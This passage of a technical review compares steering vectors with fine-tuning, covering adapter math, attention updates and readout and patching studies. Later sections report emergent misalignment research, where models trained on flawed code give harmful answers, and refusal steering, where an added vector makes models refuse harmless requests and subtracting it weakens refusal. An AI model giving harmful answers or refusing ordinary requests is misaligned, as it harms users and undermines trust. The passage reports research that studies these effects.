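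The more serious problem for a steering vector is that the required shift varies with the input. In the one-number example, it is 0.1 when h = 1 and 0.3 when h = 3. An adapter could learn to add 10%, but a fixed vector could be right for only one of the two inputs. In a real MLP, A(h) also changes from token to token, and a nearly singular A(h) can require a shift so large that the approximation fails. Adila and Cooper note that the shift has to exist for every token and consider matching the full update very hard, if not impossible.

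### Steering after the whole block

Shifting the MLP's output avoids the problem of inverting A(h). Let y = W_d m be that output, and suppose that an adapter adds By + b, where B is a matrix and b a fixed vector. Then

By + b = (B W_d) m + b

The adapter has the same effect as changing the output matrix by ΔW_d = B W_d and adding a constant. ReFT, as Adila and Cooper write it, has this form with a low-rank B. It can imitate an update to W_d if that update is also low-rank and lies in the directions B can write to. It can imitate changes to W_g and W_u only to the extent that their effects are roughly linear in y.

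Fine-tuning often changes the attention layers too, and part of that change bypasses the MLP through the skip connection. The MLP receives u = h + Attn(h), and the block outputs u + MLP(u). An adapter that takes only MLP(u) as input has no direct access to u. Adila and colleagues therefore put their adapter after the skip connection, where it takes the whole sum u + MLP(u) as input. They call this post-block steering.

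To support the choice, they measured a Llama 3.2 model on Winogrande, a set of sentence-completion questions, and found that the MLP's output was 40 to 70% as large as the block's. They take this as a limit on how much of the fine-tuning change an adapter at the MLP's output could cover. But they compared the sizes of whole vectors, not of the changes fine-tuning made to them, and most of a change could be in the MLP's output even though it is the smaller vector.

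Adding a fixed vector v to the MLP output has the same effect as adding it to the block output, since u + (MLP(u) + v) equals (u + MLP(u)) + v. For adapters, the site matters because it determines what their shift can depend on. In the extreme case W_d = 0, the MLP outputs zero for every token, so an adapter that depends only on that output can only add a constant, while a post-block adapter can still respond to u.

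Post-block steering doesn't always include everything that steering at the MLP's output can do. The adapter receives the sum of u and MLP(u) and may be unable to separate them. Adila and colleagues calculate the best a linear post-block adapter can do at copying a linear adapter on the MLP's output:

relative error = Σ_i w_i sin² θ_i

One computes it by collecting the shifts to be copied for all tokens in a data set and splitting them into patterns across the tokens. The weight w_i is pattern i's share of the shifts' total squared size, and θ_i is the angle between pattern i and the patterns present in the block outputs. The copy is perfect if all the angles are zero. In practice, adding the skip connection must not greatly change which tokens have similar activations.

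### What a weight update and a linear adapter can do separately

Proposition 4.1 in the paper by Adila and colleagues shows a difference that no choice of site removes. The proposition uses a simplified block g(x) = x + W F(x), where F stands for the MLP up to its output matrix and stays fixed. Fine-tuning adds ΔW to the output matrix, and a linear post-block adapter multiplies the block's output by I + S, where I is the identity matrix. Together they give

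ĝ(x) = (I + S)(x + (W + ΔW) F(x))

According to the proposition, the weight update and the adapter together can represent almost any function of the form Ax + B F(x), where A and B are matrices, but neither can do so alone. The coefficient of x stays at 1 without the adapter, whatever ΔW is. If only the adapter is used, it receives the sum x + W F(x), so any rescaling applies to both terms.

With both updates, setting I + S = A and W + ΔW = A⁻¹B gives Ax + B F(x). The claim includes the word "almost" because A must be invertible. The paper's appendix inverts A − I instead, but substituting that inverse into the formula doesn't give Ax + B F(x).

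A scalar example shows how each update fails. Let F be ReLU and W = 1. For x = −1 the base block gives −1 + 0 = −1, and for x = 2 it gives 2 + 2 = 4. The target outputs are −2 and 4.

| Change to the block | Output for x = −1 | Output for x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | −2 | 4 |
| None | −1 | 4 |
| Reweight F by a factor α | −1 | 2 + 2α |
| Scale the block's output by β | −β | 4β |
| Add a constant c | −1 + c | 4 + c |
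| Both updates, with W + ΔW = 0 and I + S = 2 | −2 | 4 |

Reweighting F has no effect at x = −1, where ReLU returns zero. No single scale factor works for both inputs, because β must be 2 at x = −1 and 1 at the other input. No single constant works either, because c must be −1 at x = −1 and 0 at the other input. Combining the weight update with the adapter works because the update removes the ReLU term, leaving x, and the adapter then doubles it.

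An adapter that scales the block's original output y and adds a constant can still fit the two points, since 1.2y − 0.8 gives −2 and 4. A third input, x = 0, rules it out. The base output there is 0 and the combined solution 2x also gives 0, but 1.2y − 0.8 gives −0.8.

The proposition is narrower than a general claim that steering and fine-tuning can do different things, because it assumes a linear adapter and holds F fixed. A nonlinear adapter that adds −ReLU(−y) fits all three points, since it doubles negative outputs and leaves the others unchanged. Full fine-tuning also changes the input matrices, so F need not stay fixed. With two ReLU units, an MLP can compute x itself, as ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and could then rescale x without an adapter. Adila and colleagues recognise this by restricting the example to an F that cannot represent the identity.

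### How close the adapters came to full fine-tuning

To test post-block steering, Adila and colleagues trained rank-8 linear adapters in every layer of four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the adapters with full fine-tuning on six benchmarks, covering commonsense questions, mathematics and nested list operations. The average gap was 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points. In the abstract of the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, they report a wider range of 0.4 to 1.5%.

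Some differences are larger than the averages suggest. With Qwen 3 4B, the adapter scored 74.0% on the list operations, while full fine-tuning scored 77.1%. On that model, LoRA averaged 0.8 points above full fine-tuning and the adapter averaged 0.9 points below it, although the abstract claims that the adapter consistently outperforms LoRA. The similar scores for Gemma 3 1B on Winogrande are also uninformative. Each question has two options, so full fine-tuning at 51.4% and the adapter at 50.8% did little better than guessing.

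The adapters clearly beat ReFT in most comparisons, but the ReFT baseline acted only at selected prompt tokens. Some of the advantage may therefore come from steering more tokens rather than from steering after the block. The paper acknowledges a similar problem, that its results don't fully separate the effect of where an adapter acts from the effect of how it acts.

Another variant in the experiments trained a single fixed vector for each layer, the closest match to a steering vector. It averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning. On Winogrande with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 86.6% against 86.4% for full fine-tuning, but on the list operations with Qwen 3 4B it was 11.8 points below. Replacing the vector with a rank-one adapter, whose strength depends on the input, narrowed the average gap on three of the four models. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation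 Steering* describes the same limitation in a toy classification task, where shifts that depended linearly on the activation worked better than a fixed vector.

*Joint adaptation.* Proposition 4.1 suggests training a weight update and an adapter together. When Adila and colleagues simply did so, the two learned much the same thing. Early in training with a squared-error loss, the updates grow approximately as

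S ∝ R Yᵀ and ΔW ∝ R Fᵀ

where R contains the remaining errors on all the examples, Y the block's outputs and F the features. Both products begin with R, so both updates write to combinations of the same errors. In three layers of a Llama model on Winogrande, their 50 strongest output directions lined up almost one to one. The remedy was to project the adapter's output directions so that they were perpendicular to those of the LoRA update. The cosine similarity between the shifts then fell close to zero.

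The gains were small. The paper reports that joint adaptation exceeded the limits of either method by up to 3.8%. That figure matches the result for Llama 3.2 1B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where joint adaptation scored 88.5% and rank-8 LoRA scored 84.7%. Rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more trainable parameters than the combination, scored 88.4%. Across three models and three benchmarks, joint adaptation beat rank-16 LoRA in five of nine cases, by at most 0.6 points, and lost by 5 points in one. Scores often varied by half a point or more between training runs. Two updates can represent more functions than one, but these results give little evidence that this improves accuracy on these benchmarks.

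### Matching accuracy and matching mechanism

These experiments show that training an adapter causes a model to answer more questions correctly. They don't compare the steered and fine-tuned models component by component, and there are signs that the two models compute their answers differently. Adila and Cooper computed the oracle shifts for fine-tuned models and found that they lay close to a low-dimensional subspace. They then fitted the best linear map from the base model's activations to these shifts. When they steered the base model with this map instead of the oracle, its token probabilities differed from the fine-tuned model's about as much as ReFT's did, or more. Shifts that lie in a low-dimensional subspace need not be a linear function of the activation. For example, if the activation is a single number x, the shift |x|v always lies along the direction v but isn't linear in x.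 If a linear adapter trained directly on the task matches the fine-tuned model's accuracy, it probably does so without copying that model's activations.

Two methods can also have different side effects when their accuracy on the trained task is similar. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) reports one setting in which rank-4 ReFT averaged 80.8% and rank-8 LoRA averaged 79.0% when trained separately on each of ten tasks. After training on a single task, average accuracy over 11 tasks fell by 8.4 points with ReFT and 4.1 points with LoRA. These results compare only outputs, but two models that lose different amounts of accuracy on other tasks can't be computing the same function.

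The first-order equivalence also holds only for small changes. In the one-number MLP, the approximation was off by 0.01h² when training raised W_g by 20%. If training doubled W_g, the output would become 2h². The first-order formula would give a shift of 0.5h, which produces an output of 2.25h². The error would be 0.25h², 25 times as large. The formulas also treat each layer separately, and later layers can amplify a small mismatch from an earlier one.

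Adila and colleagues found that linear adapters performed about as well as nonlinear ones on Winogrande in Qwen 3 models with at least 1.7 billion parameters, and they regard this as support for the first-order analysis. But a linear adapter can still make a large shift, so this result doesn't show that the changes stayed small enough for the formulas to hold.

### Rank-one updates inside attention

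The simplest LoRA update has rank one and adds b(aᵀx) to the output of the weight matrix it changes, where x is the input and a and b are vectors. The direction b is fixed, and only its strength aᵀx depends on the input. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes LoRA as a form of conditional steering for this reason. In an attention layer, the effect of a weight update also depends on which matrix it changes.

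The description fits well when the matrix writes to the residual stream. A query matrix doesn't, and can affect the stream only by changing how much attention each token receives. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a paper presented at ICML 2026, works out the consequences for linear attention, a simplified form that omits the softmax. The main result follows from the algebra of one head. At position i, the head computes

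s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

c_i = Σ_j s_ij x_j

o_i = W_O W_V c_i

Here s_ij is the attention score, c_i is the sum of the available tokens weighted by their scores, and o_i is what the head adds to the residual stream.

*Value and output matrices.* A rank-one change to W_V leaves the scores alone and changes the head's output by

Δo_i = (aᵀ c_i) W_O b

The expression in brackets is a single number, so every shift lies along W_O b, whatever the text. A rank-one change to W_O gives a shift of (aᵀ W_V c_i) b, which always lies along b. These results hold exactly for changes of any size.

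The shift's strength varies and can change sign, so it still isn't quite a steering vector. In the brevity example, a value update might push towards ending the answer at one token and away from it at another. It would behave like a fixed vector only if aᵀc_i were nearly constant. Some real fine-tunes appear to come close to this. Minder and colleagues (2025) added an activation difference to the model and obtained text resembling the fine-tuning data. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) partly measures the constant part, using a weight patch trained on the attention layers of Llama 3.2 3B Instruct for 12 classification tasks. With the input-dependent directions removed, the patch had a cosine similarity of 0.636 with a separately trained fixed vector. This is a correlation between two trained objects, and the removed directions let the shift adapt to the input.

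*Query and key matrices.* A rank-one change to W_Q changes the scores instead, and the output changes by

Δo_i = (aᵀ x_i) W_O W_V Σ_j (bᵀ W_K x_j) x_j

The sum runs over the tokens of the text, so the direction now depends on the context. The formula for W_K has the same structure, with aᵀx_j inside the sum and bᵀW_Q x_i outside it.

As an example, let the residual stream have two coordinates, let all four matrices be the identity, and let b = (1, 1). If the text consists of the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 2), the sum for the query update is 1·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 2) = (1, 4). If the tokens are (2, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is (4, 1). The same weight change pushes the stream in two different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.47. A value update with the same b would push along (1, 1) in both texts.

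Query and key updates can still resemble steering on some data. If all the texts contain similar mixtures of tokens, the sum points in much the same direction for each. A researcher who tested only short requests for explanations might therefore find a nearly fixed direction, but that direction might change on requests for code.

In its experiments, *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* found what the algebra predicts. Value and output updates produced activation shifts of exactly rank one. The shifts from query and key updates were spread over more directions, and these updates needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour. When all four matrices were trainable, a method called component replay, which assesses what the trained parts contribute, showed that the query and key changes mattered. Their effect also didn't simply add to that of the value and output changes.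 The formula for the head explains why. Writing P for W_O W_V, the total change is

Δo_i = (ΔP) c_i + P (Δc_i) + (ΔP)(Δc_i)

The last term is nonzero only if training changes both what the head writes and which tokens it attends to. Testing the two changes separately would miss it.

### From linear attention to softmax attention

In most language models, which keep the softmax, the effect of a query or key update still varies with the text. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) describes a query update as one fixed matrix that changes the attention weights differently for each input. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this dependence on the input. It trains low-rank changes to all four attention matrices instead of adding a fixed vector, and the resulting change in each attention score depends on both tokens involved.

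The softmax can cancel part of a steering vector's effect on attention. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) includes a theorem about attention in image-generating transformers. If a token reads from a set of other tokens and all of their keys shift by the same vector, the attention weights don't change, because the shift multiplies every term in the softmax by the same factor. Without the softmax, the key shift would not cancel. If the values of those tokens all shift by the same vector, the head's output shifts by that vector, since the weights sum to one.

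The same algebra describes an idealised language model with a vector v added to the residual stream at every position. If we ignore normalisation and position encoding, the key shift cancels in the softmax and the value shift adds the constant W_O W_V v to the head's output. The query shifts by W_Q v, which changes the score of each token j by (W_Q v)ᵀ(W_K x_j). This change differs between tokens, so a fixed vector can redirect attention even in this simple case.

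In real models the key shift rarely cancels completely. Many models rotate queries and keys by position, so the same shift affects attention scores differently depending on the distance between tokens. If the researcher steers only the generated tokens, the prompt's keys don't shift. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) avoids these complications by steering only the queries, which limits the direct effect on the attention scores to a single term.

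Evidence from a trained softmax model suggests that both kinds of attention update matter. In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 LoRA on the query, key and value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B, separately on four data sets of instructions, code and dialogue. They then switched off the update to one type of matrix at a time and measured how much the probability of the adapted model's preferred token changed. The value updates accounted for about 46% of the summed effects, and the query and key updates for about 27% each. This is causal evidence that much of the adaptation went through the query and key matrices, whose updates least resemble steering. But the shares come from separate ablations, so they don't measure the interaction term, and they ignore whether an update raised or lowered the probability.

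Zuo and colleagues also intervened on the outputs of whole layers. The MLPs accounted for 58.4% of the effect, although LoRA had changed none of their weights. A separate experiment replaced single outputs with ones recorded while LoRA was switched off, and the MLPs again accounted for part of the effect. Their outputs changed because the attention updates had altered the residual stream they take as input.

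## Readout studies: what each intervention writes into the residual stream

The algebra shows which activation shifts a steering vector or a weight update can produce, but not which ones training produces. To find out, researchers translate the shift into tokens or project it onto a direction whose meaning they have already tested. These readings are correlational until researchers test them with an intervention. Two of the four main studies read trained steering vectors and the other two read fine-tuned models, so no study applied the same reading to both for the same behaviour.

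### Steering vectors trained for mathematics

A steering vector can come very close to fine-tuning in its effect on outputs if researchers train it for the same goal. Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, trained one vector for each layer of seven Qwen and Llama models and left the original weights unchanged. They used reinforcement learning. The model wrote several solutions to each mathematics problem, and a solution earned a reward only if its final answer was correct. Training then made each solution more or less probable in proportion to

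r − b

where r is the solution's reward and b is the average reward for that problem. They also trained all the weights by reinforcement learning, which gave fully tuned models for comparison. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the vectors added only 0.0016% more parameters. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks for five of the models.

| Model | Original | Steering vectors | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
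|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.2% | 36.4% | 37.1% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.1% | 42.3% | 41.3% | 107% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 24.8% | 43.3% | 43.5% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 21.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 9.1% | 11.5% | 68% |

The vectors also matched full fine-tuning on the two remaining models, which have 1.5 billion parameters each.

Sinii and colleagues interpreted the vectors using a form of the logit lens on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this time trained on GSM8K. They computed the cosine similarity between each vector and every token's row in the output matrix, then had a language model sort the 50 closest tokens into topics. The topics included programming terms and proper names at layer 2, words such as "correctness" and "confirmation" at layer 17, and connectives such as "because" and "therefore" at layer 30. The researchers suggest that the model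 checks its steps in the middle layers and connects statements near the end.

That interpretation goes further than the evidence. The similarities are correlational, and the paper acknowledges that the lens leaves out whatever later layers do to the vector. A vector at layer 2 has 29 more layers to pass through, so its resemblance to programming terms may explain little of its effect on the answer. The fully tuned models were used only to compare accuracy. Nobody read their activations, so the equal scores don't show that full fine-tuning strengthens the same directions.

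### The last-layer vector as a bias on the first token

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, later trained a vector at one layer at a time, which removes the interactions between vectors at different layers. They used Qwen2.5-Math 7B (28 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (32 layers). With sampled answers, the Qwen model averaged 14.3% before training and 43.8% after full fine-tuning. Most single vectors raised the average to between 35% and 40%. These averages come from three evaluation seeds, which capture variation in sampling but not in training.

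The vectors at layers 23 and 24 reached only 21%. To locate the problem, the researchers trained new vectors at successive points between layers 24 and 25. Accuracy largely recovered once they placed the vector after the normalisation step at the start of layer 25. A vector can therefore do badly at one layer because of how the next layer rescales it, even if steering works well at the layers before and after it.

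The vector at the last layer reached 29.4%, about half of the gain from full fine-tuning. The logit lens is more reliable here because no later layer can transform the vector. The closest token was "To", with a cosine similarity of 0.37. "To" also had the largest increase in probability on 1,000 problems, mainly at the first position of the answer.

A fixed vector can have such a selective effect because the softmax also depends on the scores the model already gives. Suppose the vector adds 3 to the score of "To" at every position. If the model would have opened its answer with "To" 10% of the time, the probability rises to 69%. In the middle of a sentence, where the probability of "To" is 0.001%, it rises only to 0.02%.

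To test whether the opening token explains the gain from the last-layer vector, Sinii and colleagues appended "To" to each prompt and let the unsteered model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This is causal evidence that opening with "To" is enough to produce most of the improvement. The model could already solve those extra problems, without any change to its weights, when its answer started with "To".

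The effect was weaker in Llama. The last-layer vector raised accuracy from 11.7% to 14.7%, compared with 26.4% for full fine-tuning. The tokens closest to the vector were "final" and "Step", with similarities of only 0.12 and 0.11. The vector mostly promoted "Step" at the first position, and appending "Step" to the prompt also helped the unsteered model. When the model always chose its most probable token, this prefix helped more than the vector did, perhaps because the vector also acts on later tokens, where it may do harm. Training on a second set of problems again produced vectors that promoted "To" in Qwen and "Step" in Llama.

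### The penultimate-layer vector

A vector added one layer earlier passes through the final block before it reaches the output matrix. In Qwen, it raised accuracy to 36.9%, compared with 29.4% for the last-layer vector. Sinii and colleagues used a form of path patching to test which parts of that block mattered. They added the same vector at different points in the block, or to the inputs of single attention heads, and compared benchmark accuracy.

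Adding the vector after the whole block lowered accuracy to about the level of the last-layer vector, so the block does more than carry the vector forward. Adding it after attention but before the MLP preserved over half the gain. Letting it also enter the queries or keys of any single head made little difference, but letting it enter the values of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain.

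A uniform shift in a head's values only adds a fixed vector to its output, so this last result doesn't mean that attention moved the information between tokens. The MLP then receives two fixed shifts, one from the skip connection and one from the head. This argument leaves out the normalisation before attention. To check whether a single shift would be enough, the researchers trained a new vector directly between attention and the MLP. It averaged 38.8%, at least as good as the original. A vector can therefore achieve the whole gain without using the last attention layer, although the new vector may not work the same way as the original.

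In Llama, adding the vector after attention preserved about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A new vector trained there averaged 19.9%, compared with 20.1% for the original. Either the original vector also bypasses attention, or several heads contribute together.

In selected examples from Qwen, the vector raised the probability of "To" at the start, of "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", and of newlines and Python comment markers. Sinii and colleagues think this may discourage the model from finishing too early. They forced "To" but not the later tokens, so nobody knows how much each of those contributes. Benchmark accuracy is based on whole generated answers, so it shows that the MLP matters for solving problems but not at which tokens.

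### How earlier shifts change as they propagate

Vectors at most layers gave similar accuracy, which could mean that an early vector turns into a later one as it passes through the network. To test this, Sinii and colleagues subtracted unsteered activations from steered ones at each later layer.

They measured how closely the shift at each token agreed with the average shift. For the vector at layer 0 of the Qwen model, the cosine similarity was 0.96 one layer later. It fell to 0.31 by layer 25, then rose to 0.57 at the last layer. The shift began as a fixed vector, came to depend heavily on the text, and then became more uniform again near the output. In Llama, agreement was lowest in the middle layers.

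The shifts did not turn into the vectors trained at later layers. In Qwen, the shift from the layer-14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the vector trained at layer 15, but only 0.11 with the one trained at layer 20. Nearly perpendicular vectors can still cause the same behaviour, so the researchers trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. None matched the originals' accuracy. The researchers concluded that steering at different layers relies on different learned mechanisms.

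The perpendicular vectors show that direction matters within those two layers, but not whether vectors from different layers act through the same later components. The average shifts at the output suggest some convergence. In Qwen, the shifts from vectors at every layer but the last had pairwise similarities of at least 0.75. The last-layer vector's shift had a similarity of only about 0.21 with the others, so that vector produced half of the full fine-tuning gain through a rather different change to the final residual stream.

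Sinii and colleagues also moved complete sets of vectors between related models. With one prompt template, vectors from Llama 3.1 8B gave the Instruct version 74% of the gain it got from its own vectors. With the template from the main experiments, the Instruct model scored 11.8% without the transferred vectors and 11.7% with them. The results may differ because a template changes which opening words are plausible, and therefore how useful a token bias is, but the experiment didn't test this.

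### A topic-wide offset after narrow fine-tuning

Steering adds a constant shift at the chosen layer by design, but fine-tuning need not produce one. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) looked for such a shift in 33 fine-tuned models, derived from seven chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six had been trained to play a game in which they had to hide a word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences.

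The researchers ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they computed

d_j = average over texts of (h_FT,j − h_base,j)

separately for each of the first five token positions j. Averaging cancels much of what varies between texts and leaves the part of the shift that is always there.

Reading these averages with the logit lens and Patchscopes often revealed the training topic. The top tokens included "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking, and "stocks" and "investments" for one trained on risky financial advice. At the best of the five positions, a language model judged 20 to 80% of the top 20 Patchscopes tokens relevant to the training data, depending on the fine-tuned model. The percentages were lower for the logit lens.

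To measure how informative the readings were, the researchers gave them to an automated agent based on GPT-5, together with samples of steered text. The agent could also prompt both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded the description.

| Information available to the agent | Broad objective identified | High grade for detail |
|---|---|---|
| Readings and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
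| Readings and no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| No readings and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The readings also clearly helped in a rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent and several other graders. The agent's success shows that the activations contain information about the training topic, but not that the fine-tuned model uses it.

Minder and colleagues added a multiple of d_j to the fine-tuned model at every token, using the largest multiple that kept the text coherent. The steered text resembled the fine-tuning data more closely than unsteered text did, which is some evidence that d_j affects the output. For example, when they asked the steered finance model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about tripling risk to increase returns. However, the fine-tuned model already contained this offset, so the test only amplified it and doesn't show whether adding d_j to the original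 model would make it behave like the fine-tuned one.

A more direct test patched only one direction. At every token, the researchers replaced the fine-tuned activation with

P h_base + (I − P) h_FT, where P = d dᵀ / ‖d‖²

This patch takes the part of the activation along d from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model. The test used small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models fine-tuned on false facts. In all three, the patch worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data much more than patching control directions did. On unrelated text, it improved the Qwen and Llama models' predictions and made Gemma's slightly worse, by about as much as the control patches did.

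The offset therefore helps the models predict their fine-tuning data, but in two of the three it makes prediction worse on other data. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by representing every text as if it were about baking. In line with this, the trace weakened when they mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 training documents, and it was clearly weaker even with one tenth as much web text as training documents. With equal amounts, the agents' average grade fell below the level for identifying the broad objective.

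Mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well. This effect was large in Llama but much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, so the offset can shrink a lot while a model still retains much of what it learned. The offset is therefore only part of what fine-tuning changed.

Fine-tuning can change a model considerably and still give a weak reading. If training shifts the activations by v on half of all texts and by −v on the other half, the average difference is zero. The same study found that ordinary chat tuning, which changes a model's behaviour considerably, left little or no readable trace. An offset like this may therefore be characteristic of narrow training data rather than of fine-tuning in general.

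### Movement along a misalignment direction

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of some models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on a narrow harmful task. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning produce it. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, then asked it eight questions unrelated to code.

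They defined a misalignment direction p as the mean activation on misaligned answers minus the mean on aligned ones. For each fine-tuned model, they measured the average activation difference Δ on a fixed set of texts and computed cos(Δ, p). The cosine is positive if training moved the model towards misalignment, as p represents it, and negative if training moved it away. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned model.

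| Training | Misaligned answers | cos(Δ, p) |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

At low ranks, LoRA and full fine-tuning differ in both behaviour and direction. Only the rank-64 LoRA model behaves much like the fully tuned one while having the opposite sign, and there was only one run at that rank. The individual signs are better supported, since full fine-tuning gave a negative value in all four runs on the instruction-tuned model (mean −0.07), and LoRA at rank 32 moved the model in the positive direction in five runs.

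The negative sign has little to do with the security flaws, however. Drake and Eberstadt also trained models on safe answers to the same coding requests. Full fine-tuning on these answers gave a mean of −0.065 over four runs, almost the same as with flawed code, while LoRA gave values near zero. So the flawed code accounts for LoRA's movement towards misalignment, but full fine-tuning moved the model away from misalignment with either kind of code. Full fine-tuning of the base model gave only weakly negative values, which varied between runs.

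The researchers estimated p from LoRA-trained models, including some they then measured, which favours a positive reading for LoRA. Full fine-tuning used twice LoRA's learning rate, which could also affect the comparison. All the signs come from one model size in one family. The pattern in the table may not hold for smaller models, because LoRA produced few misaligned answers at any rank in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

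The movement along p is also a small part of the total change. A cosine of −0.10 means that 1% of the squared length of Δ lies along p, and +0.17 means 3%. Drake and Eberstadt also measured movement along the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned one. They fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model on flawed or safe code, using either LoRA or full fine-tuning, and all four shifts had cosines between −0.75 and −0.80 with this direction. More than half of the squared length of each shift therefore pointed back towards the base model. LoRA and full fine-tuning had similar effects along this axis but moved the model in opposite directions along p, so measuring only one of these axes would be misleading.

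Even a small component can affect behaviour. When the researchers added p to a different model that shared only the pretraining, 2.8% of its answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. They also fully tuned a model on bad medical advice, after which 21% of its answers were misaligned. Removing that model's own misalignment direction from its activations lowered the rate to 10%, but removing the direction derived from code did not lower it.

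These interventions show that misalignment directions can influence answers, but not that moving away from p keeps the model trained on flawed code well behaved. The researchers added p back to that model and saw no increase in misaligned answers, but the same intervention failed in their positive control model, so the test was inconclusive. Another experiment makes this explanation less likely. While fully fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, the researchers steered it away from its misalignment direction. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50% on average over three runs, while steering with random directions of the same size did not raise it. The researchers think the training process compensated for the steering.

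### Comparing the readings

A token bias near the output, a topic-wide offset and movement along a trait direction are different findings, and a method that detects one can miss another completely. For example, the Qwen model's last-layer vector alone accounts for half of the gain from full fine-tuning, but an activation difference taken at the middle layer, as Minder and colleagues took it, would be exactly zero because the vector changes nothing before the last layer. A logit lens at the last layer would immediately show "To". Similarly, projecting a baking model's activations onto a misalignment axis would give a number, but that number would not reveal the baking topic.

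Brevity is ambiguous in the same way. A chat model might give short answers because the end-of-answer token has a constant advantage, because the model represents every text as a summary, or because training moved it along a direction for terseness. A constant token advantage should matter only where stopping is already plausible, and a different prompt format could weaken it. If the model represents every text as a summary, this should be visible in its activations even on the first few tokens of an unrelated web page. The effect of a terseness direction is harder to predict because it depends on how later layers respond and what else training changed.

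The three can also be parts of one process. A shift along a trait direction in the middle layers may pass through an MLP and raise one token's score at the output. A projection and a logit lens would then measure the same effect at different depths. The convergence that Sinii and colleagues found at the output is consistent with this. Testing it would require restoring the base activation along the trait direction and checking whether the token bias disappears.

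## Patching steered runs: how a steering vector reaches the output

To find the components that carry a steering vector's effect to the output, researchers have to restore or replace activations in the steered run. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) did this across the later layers of three chat models: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Their main vector was the mean activation on harmful requests minus the mean activation on harmless ones. Adding it makes the models refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. They chose refusal because it responds strongly to steering, which gives a large effect to trace.

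### From pairs of prompts to pairs of runs

Cheng and colleagues patched activations between steered and unsteered runs on the same text instead of between two prompts, so the steering vector was the only difference between the runs. They also measured the effect over a whole answer, not just on the next token.

Suppose a user asks how to bake bread, and the steered model answers "I cannot help with that". The researchers feed this answer to both the steered run and the base run, one token at a time. At the first position, the steered run predicts "I" and the base run might predict "Sure", so the measure is the score of "I" minus the score of "Sure". At the next position, both runs have "I" in their text. The steered run predicts "cannot" and the base run might predict "recommend", so the measure is the score of "cannot" minus the score of "recommend". The researchers leave out positions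 where both runs predict the same token.

At each remaining position, they estimate how much every connection contributes. A connection carries the output of one component, u, to the input of a later one, v:

score(u → v) ≈ (u_steered − u_base) · (average of ∇_v m)

Here m is the logit difference, and ∇_v m is its gradient with respect to v's input. The average covers ten steering strengths between zero and full strength, the integrated-gradients correction for nonlinear effects. The researchers then average each connection's score over all positions and answers. They repeat the procedure on the base model's own answers, where the scores measure movement away from the steered behaviour. For Gemma, the two kinds of text gave roughly 40,000 token positions.

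Averaging over token positions can hide a component that matters at only a few of them. In Llama, 97 steered refusals of harmless requests contained 1,051 tokens in total, while the 97 ordinary answers to the same requests contained 7,322. If every token counts equally, a head that matters only when the model begins to refuse could get a low score.

### The size of the circuit

To build a circuit, the researchers kept the highest-scoring connections that formed complete paths from the steering layer to the output. They then steered the model with every other connection restored to its base value. They called a circuit faithful if it preserved at least 85% of the steering effect on the logit difference.

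| Model | Steering layer | Connections from that layer on | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 20 | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The connections outside the circuit alone preserved almost none of the effect. This is causal evidence because the test restored actual activations rather than relying on the gradient estimate. But the 85% refers to differences between token scores on a fixed text, so it doesn't mean 85% of freely generated answers would stay the same. Although 16,100 connections are a small share of Qwen's total, they are far too many to read as a step-by-step explanation.

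### Three vectors and largely the same circuit

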